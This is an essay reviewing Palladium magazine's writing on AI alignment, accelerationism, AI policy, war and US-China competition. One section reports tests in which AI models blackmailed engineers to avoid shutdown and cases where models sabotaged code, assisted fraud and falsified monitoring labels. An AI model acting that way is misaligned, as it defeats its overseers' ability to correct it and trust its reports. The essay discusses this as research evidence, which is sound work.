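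His essays apply different standards to intelligence and alignment. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, he says that the limits of computation need not prevent AGI, because an approximate solution would do. In *God Hates Singletons*, he considers approximate alignment only briefly. But an AI that nobody can prove safe may behave well for a very long time, and people already depend on bridges, courts and other people without such proof. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* also draws on Gödel and the limits of computation, but allows that the lack of perfect alignment "might be fine".

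Tivy's best defence is that an approximately intelligent program can make mistakes and remain useful, while one bad mistake by an approximately aligned superintelligence could be permanent. In *Make Yourself Human Again*, a talk to Mormon transhumanists, Tivy (2024) added that humans prove general intelligence is possible, but nobody has a comparable example of stable values. These points make alignment look difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible, and the theorems support his case less than he suggests. He says that attempts to design programs that cooperate by proving things about each other run into the limits these theorems set. In 2014, however, researchers working with MIRI used Löb's theorem to prove that two simple programs of this kind would cooperate.

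A singleton may also need less unity than he assumes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, allowed for a democratic singleton with rival factions, according to Splice Today's *A Future World Order*. A divided system could still enforce a few basic rules, such as a ban on killing humans, if most factions supported them.

### Perry's objection to benevolent AI

Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, doubts that alignment is feasible and also objects to it as a goal. In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Perry (2023) argues that people who ask how to make AI benevolent have already decided to let it act for them. They hope to work out what humanity wants, give the answer to a machine and leave it to make the important decisions. Perry thinks this hope comes from a fear that humans are too stupid or wicked to govern themselves.

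Perry also doubts that there is a fixed answer. People's stated values depend on their upbringing, culture and bad experiences, and change in new surroundings. Someone who grew up with harsh parents may keep seeking out harsh friends while sincerely claiming to want safety and love. An AI that relied on what this person said could make the problem worse. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) makes the related argument that human morality is too varied and changeable for the phrase "universally moral" AI to have a clear meaning.

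Perry would prefer AI that helps people understand themselves. In one example, a man called Jimmy tells a chatbot diary that everything is terrible. The chatbot asks what happened, helps him remember other times he felt the same way and asks what they had in common. Jimmy gradually realizes that thinking he is not worth people's time is a habit. The chatbot doesn't need a theory of human values because it only asks questions and points out patterns.

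LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023), in *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*, shared the essay and received mixed replies. One commenter, Viliam, liked the chatbot but pointed out that people were already running language models in loops to make them act as agents, and that choosing not to build such systems would not stop others. Viliam also worried that a company could use its AI therapist to learn people's weaknesses and sell them things. The gears to ascension defended part of Perry's case, arguing that a failed attempt to build a benevolent ruler could leave people with a bad one, and that it would be safer to give everyone their own AI, which outsiders could inspect.

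Perry's argument is strongest against an AI that makes permanent decisions for everyone. It is weaker against alignment in general, because an AI could leave most choices to people and still need to be trustworthy. Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends its Claude models to have, without waiting for a complete theory of human values (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026). Even Jimmy's chatbot would need something similar, since its makers would have to stop it from manipulating him.

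### Tivy's answer to Nick Land

The English philosopher Nick Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". D’Ancona says in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that technology billionaires and far-right thinkers later took up Land's ideas. Tivy considers Land the most serious advocate of accelerationism, which here means welcoming the replacement of humans by machines.

In Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), Tivy explains that Land sees capitalism as an artificial intelligence. In this view, markets and companies began as tools for human purposes but increasingly serve their own growth, with people as one of their inputs. Competition rewards intelligence and punishes anyone who tries to slow it down. Tivy had once told Land that the system must keep serving human purposes, and Land called him a monkey socialist, but Tivy now thinks Land was mostly right.

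Tivy disagrees with Land about what people should do. He argues that nobody has a duty to help machines replace humanity, even if they are certain to do so. Competition works because separate agents look after their own interests, he says, so a person who sacrifices everything for the progress of intelligence has misunderstood Land's theory. He advises readers to stop worrying about the fate of the species, increase their own power to act, and become "the unsafe superintelligence that you fear to see in the world".

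Tivy is right that a prediction does not create an obligation. But his advice does nothing to prevent the outcome he predicts, and some of the people who follow it may run AI companies. He accepts this risk as "part of the game". He also dismisses nearly all collective causes as a drain on individual strength, which is a strange position for a founder of Palladium, a magazine whose theory of government depends on groups that act together.

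All four essays reject the idea of a benevolent superhuman AI that governs on humanity's behalf. Perry and Tivy also agree that human values change, and both want people to exercise more agency. But Perry blames fear of an arms race for helping to create one, and says the sense of urgency comes from AI safety ideology. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, Tivy says the danger is real and asks readers to choose between replacing humanity and stopping AGI.

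Tivy's view of the danger is consistent across his essays, but his proposed response changes. In August 2023 he presented stopping AGI as a way for humanity to survive. In November he told readers to leave humanity's long-term future to God. In December he wanted to slow the growth of computing power, partly so that whatever replaced humans would develop less chaotically, but he thought permanent human control would be another doomed singleton. He said in the 2024 talk that he had once belonged to the AI safety camp, and the essays may record his loss of faith in it. A reader could accept his account of the danger and still prefer his August conclusion, since a long delay would be valuable even if it could not last forever.

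### AI agents and alignment in 2026

In August 2023 Tivy wrote that ChatGPT was not much closer to defending itself than a garden rake. The comparison was soon outdated. As of late 2026, AI agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Some models have also resisted human control in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes earlier Anthropic experiments in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary of the same name, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

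That figure does not show how often models would do this in ordinary use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to provide something "visceral" to describe to policymakers. But Anthropic has also published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. This evidence counts against the dinner guest's view that a machine could never be an opponent. It only partly supports Tivy's argument, because the AGI Tivy describes could run its own mines and factories, while present agents still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs.

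Anthropic has had some success in correcting the behaviour, and reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on cases similar to the test improved its score but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its misbehaviour in the test to about zero. In some of these dilemmas, the person could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. The model applied what it learned from these cases when it was under pressure itself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

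These results count against Tivy's claim that alignment without a singleton amounts to "relatively trivial techniques". They also suggest that a model can learn principles without anyone first producing a complete account of human values, which Perry thinks is impossible. But the model trained on cases close to the test scored better on that test and no better in the separate audits, so a good score on one test can be a poor predictor of behaviour elsewhere.

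Anthropic's researchers could switch these models off, study them and retrain them, which is the ordinary trial and error that Tivy accepts for weaker systems. He could fairly say that the researchers' success doesn't affect his argument about superhuman AI. But he imagined that the first serious failure might also be the last, and developers have now seen models try to avoid shutdown before any of them was powerful enough to succeed. How useful that early warning is depends on whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. A superhuman AI would face situations that nobody had been able to test, where narrow training is most likely to fail.

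## Essays on AI politics, war and competition with China

Palladium writes about AI more often than it used to. Its newer essays are less about whether humans could control a superhuman machine and more about which companies, armies and governments will control AI in the meantime. The table counts articles whose title or summary concerns AI, excluding editors' notices.

| Period | Articles | On AI |
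|---|---|---|
| 3 January to 18 April 2025 | 16 | 2 |
| 14 November 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 16 | 4 |
| 20 July to 13 November 2026 | 18 | 7 |

Six of the latest seven mention AI explicitly. The seventh, Daniel Painter's *Wiring Capital to Compute*, proposes a market to connect American capital with the demand for computing power. AI's share has grown from an eighth to more than a third, though the samples are small and Palladium's summaries miss some essays, including one from April 2026 that discusses AI at length.

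### Landau-Taylor's case against slowing AI down

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that the campaign to slow AI down would fail even if the campaigners' fears were correct. He works at Burja's firm, Bismarck Analysis, and knows many of the campaigners because he was active on LessWrong from about 2012 to 2016. He calls them "AI doomers", which he admits is rude, but says they have no agreed name for themselves. He uses "AGI" to mean the kind of system they fear, one that could outthink all of humanity and act on its own.

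He begins with their forecasts, arguing that philosophers can make a consistent case that AGI is possible, but nobody has a good argument for when it will arrive. He says forecasters rely on the intuitions of experts who already agree with them, and that turning an intuition into a probability distribution gives it no better basis. He notes that Yudkowsky also opposes this practice.

Without knowing when AGI will arrive, nobody can tell whether a delay would help. Landau-Taylor thinks American government is getting worse, so he disputes campaigners' assumption that society would handle AGI better in 2032 than in 2027. He would have trusted Eisenhower's administration with a new technology more than Obama's, and Obama's more than Biden's. Like Burja, he believes institutions decay for long periods between short recoveries, so a delay could easily push AGI into a worse time. If he thought AGI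 was coming soon, he would want it to come even sooner. He advises worried people to repair institutions instead, since that would be useful whenever AGI came.

His most damaging evidence concerns the AI companies. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and Tallinn also invested early. Yudkowsky's ideas inspired OpenAI's founders. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board. In 2021 Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which soon raised $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Landau-Taylor says he asked two rationalist leaders in 2013 whether their warnings might speed up AI. Both agreed this was plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh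 that risk.

The main facts about the money are well documented. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei. But Landau-Taylor exaggerates when he says that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei's household "controls Anthropic". She is its president, but Dario is chief executive, and an independent trust has the right to choose a majority of the board. Landau-Taylor mentions this trust himself, because Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation was briefly a trustee.

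He also says the couple oversaw "approximately all funding" for effective altruist organisations, but he describes Bankman-Fried as the movement's second-largest donor. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky had stopped running Open Philanthropy before the essay appeared.

Landau-Taylor also suggests that safety advocates accelerated AI more than anyone else, which is harder to show. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts that OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018 using the transformer, a design Google had introduced a year earlier. Google had commercial reasons to work on language regardless of what Yudkowsky wrote. Without the safety movement, chatbots would probably have come later, but nobody can say by how much.

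Landau-Taylor expects campaigners to repeat the mistake in Washington. If they convince the government that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, he thinks the government will develop it for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies for a century. The same researchers would then do the same work in government laboratories.

### What a delay could buy

Ben Pace shared *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on LessWrong, saying that he disagreed with much of it but couldn't easily recall a better critique by an outsider. One commenter there objected that most people who want to buy time want it for alignment research, and that technical knowledge tends to accumulate, while governments may get better or worse.

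Suppose the chance of handling AGI well equals technical readiness multiplied by institutional competence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. This assumes both are necessary, since a good alignment method is of little use if companies ignore it, and even a capable regulator cannot enforce a method that nobody has invented. The numbers below are invented.

| Scenario | Readiness | Competence | Chance of success |
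|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives now | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Five-year delay, no research progress | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Five-year delay, slow progress | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Five-year delay, fast progress | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Competence falls by a fifth during the delay, so readiness has to rise by a quarter, to 0.50, to offset the loss. Landau-Taylor barely considers readiness. Once it is included, a delay can help even while government declines, and the disagreement is then about how quickly alignment research advances.

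Landau-Taylor could reply that safety research also comes from institutions, and he thinks universities are full of fraud. According to Transformer, AI companies now do much of the safety work, so a pause that cut their income might cut this research too. A delay would work best if it held back more powerful models but left researchers free to study the existing ones.

Some of Landau-Taylor's critics are more pessimistic than he is. The commenter who raised the point about technical progress doubted that even a century of work would solve the problem, and had come to put more weight on making humans more intelligent. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI until humans are more intelligent. Landau-Taylor considers this plan hopelessly impractical, but credits it with following from its premises. He thinks the necessary technology would probably take a century or more. Another commenter pointed out that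 this forecast has no better basis than the ones he rejects.

A delay might also give governments more time to learn from accidents and respond. In the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on the essay, a commenter who agreed with much of Landau-Taylor's history argued that dangerous AI would probably do limited damage before it could threaten everyone. This argument assumes that governments would notice a warning and act on it, but not that they would improve.

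### AI progress and American policy since the essay

Landau-Taylor's scepticism about forecasts looks weaker than it did in January 2025. QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) that the best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. AI's progress at doing AI research is more relevant to AGI. OpenAI estimated in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

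Neither figure shows when AGI will arrive, and success at short tasks may not carry over to long projects. But forecasters now have measurements of how much AI research AI can do. Landau-Taylor was right that nobody had a reliable date, but he made a stronger claim in the section heading "There is No Reason to Think Superintelligence is Coming Soon".

His prediction about government is partly right. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race", which treated AI as a contest with one victor, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. Daniel Francis wrote in Palladium in August 2026 that the armed forces have used commercial models for tasks including choosing targets in Iran. He also says that US Cyber Command's AI budget grew by 2,660% in a year, but the Breaking Defense article he links to describes a budget request.

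Safety campaigners are only partly to blame for this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that fear of China reaching AGI first was one reason the Biden administration restricted advanced chips. It also describes a 2021 warning about China from a national commission filled with industry insiders and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Rivalry with China gave officials a reason to pursue AI even if they had never worried about human extinction.

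The government has not taken research away from the companies, and it has sometimes held them back. In 2026 it temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable model out of concern that people might use it as a cyberweapon. Congress has also considered the kind of regulation campaigners wanted. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department, which also maintains America's nuclear weapons, test advanced models before release. Their bill also required the department to prepare options for superintelligence, including nationalisation, which in that respect brought it closer to Landau-Taylor's prediction.

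"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) compares three larger proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None has become law, so they are evidence of what lobbying can get onto the agenda, but little evidence of what the government will do. They do show that Washington can consider restricting AI and using it in war at the same time, which Landau-Taylor didn't expect.

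### Later criticism of AI forecasters

Landau-Taylor returned to forecasting in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which compares fear of AI with earlier predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. He dates the first popular prediction of this kind to the years after the First World War. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. By Landau-Taylor's estimate, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution.

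He thinks these fears develop in much the same way. Intellectuals describe an extreme case that would be fatal, and some of them illustrate how it could happen within a decade or two. They state their assumptions, but activists and journalists drop the caveats. People wait for 20 or 30 years and then lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

His AI examples include a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when transformative AI would arrive by studying a path she called "relatively unrealistic" but simpler to analyse. He also criticises Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers, and cites Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock for the view that such predictions are uninformative. Karger and Tetlock nevertheless ran a tournament in 2022 to collect forecasts of extinction risks, including AI, which suggests they saw some value in collecting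 them.

The history is a good reason to examine vivid scenarios closely, but we can infer little from it about the danger of AI. Landau-Taylor accepts this and asks readers to judge each prediction on its technical merits. Some of his cases also support the people who gave the warnings, because the disasters failed to arrive partly because people took the danger seriously. He says that wealthy countries cleaned up pollution because their governments required new equipment in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Past survival is also weak evidence about extinction, since nobody could look back on a prediction of extinction that came true.

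In *Rationalism and Divergent Sinomodernity*, published by Palladium in October 2026, Farrell Gregory asks why Americans who forecast AI capabilities misread China. Members of the rationalist community have asked the same question. The LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects failed predictions, including one by the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk, and criticizes the community for not examining its mistakes.

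A selection of bad predictions can't show how often forecasters were wrong. But misjudging China matters in practice, because a pause by American companies alone looks much safer to someone who thinks nobody else is close. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises a different error, the assumption that a country with transformative AI could put it to use almost at once. Its author has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have described AGI as two years away the whole time.

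### Robots, open models and the power of states

*War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes an attack by Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade near Lyptsi in December 2024. Dozens of ground vehicles and drones overran Russian positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Severini argues that robotic warfare moves the source of state power from citizens to firms, and that a new social contract will follow.

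Governments that depended on mass armies had a strong reason to keep ordinary people healthy and loyal, and the world wars helped many of them win votes and pensions. An army of machines would weaken that reason, but soldiers piloted the machines at Lyptsi, and Ukraine still needs many infantry soldiers. Firms don't automatically gain the power that citizens lose. The American government restricted Fable, which shows that a state can still give orders to a company whose technology it wants.

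Francis is more worried that those companies will run out of money. In *American AI May Not Survive Chinese Open-Source*, he looks at Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. Francis says it performed about as well as Fable on benchmarks. One theory is that Chinese companies save money through distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a better one.

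Francis points out that research and training can make up more than half of what a leading American company spends on computing. A business that runs a free model avoids this cost and can charge less. He fears that if American companies then cut back on research, the United States could lose a permanent military advantage, because AI that improves itself might keep increasing its lead.

Francis considers discouraging large companies from using foreign open models, but prefers government subsidies. Under that plan, the public would get weakened models, while the government would help pay for the strongest ones and keep full access to them. This is close to the military programme that Landau-Taylor predicted, though Francis justifies it mainly by competition with China.

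The gap between open and closed models is small enough to make his concern reasonable. Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, the area that matters most to Francis's military argument.

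These figures measure ability and don't directly measure sales. Some customers will pay more for a model that is three months ahead, as Francis acknowledges, and others will take the cheaper one. The figures also make his idea of a permanent advantage harder to believe, since Chinese companies have so far stayed close behind. He proposes keeping the best models secret so that rivals cannot copy them, but that would reduce what American companies could earn from them.

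Open models could also weaken American diplomacy. In *The Limits of AI as an Economic Weapon* (October 2026), Max Bessler warns that a market split between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones could deny the United States one of its best tools for economic coercion. A threat to cut off access works only on customers with no alternative. If the alternative is three months behind, many could switch without losing much. China would gain only limited leverage in return, because it can't withdraw a model once someone has downloaded it. The United States could still pressure countries through the chips they need to run the models.

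In May 2024, Palladium published "My Last Five Years of Work" by Avital Balwit, who works at Anthropic. Balwit expected AI to replace many workers within a few years, possibly including the author, and asked whether people could be happy without jobs. The essay is fairly hopeful. Balwit argues that much of the misery of unemployment comes from lost income and shame, which a society could reduce if it shared the wealth and nobody expected to work.

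Severini's argument raises a problem for this hope, because a government that no longer needed its people as soldiers or workers would have less reason to share anything with them. Oil states are a partial precedent. Kuwait and Qatar get far more revenue from oil and gas than from taxing their citizens, yet still give them generous benefits. But the citizens have little say in government, and the migrants who do most of the work receive much less.
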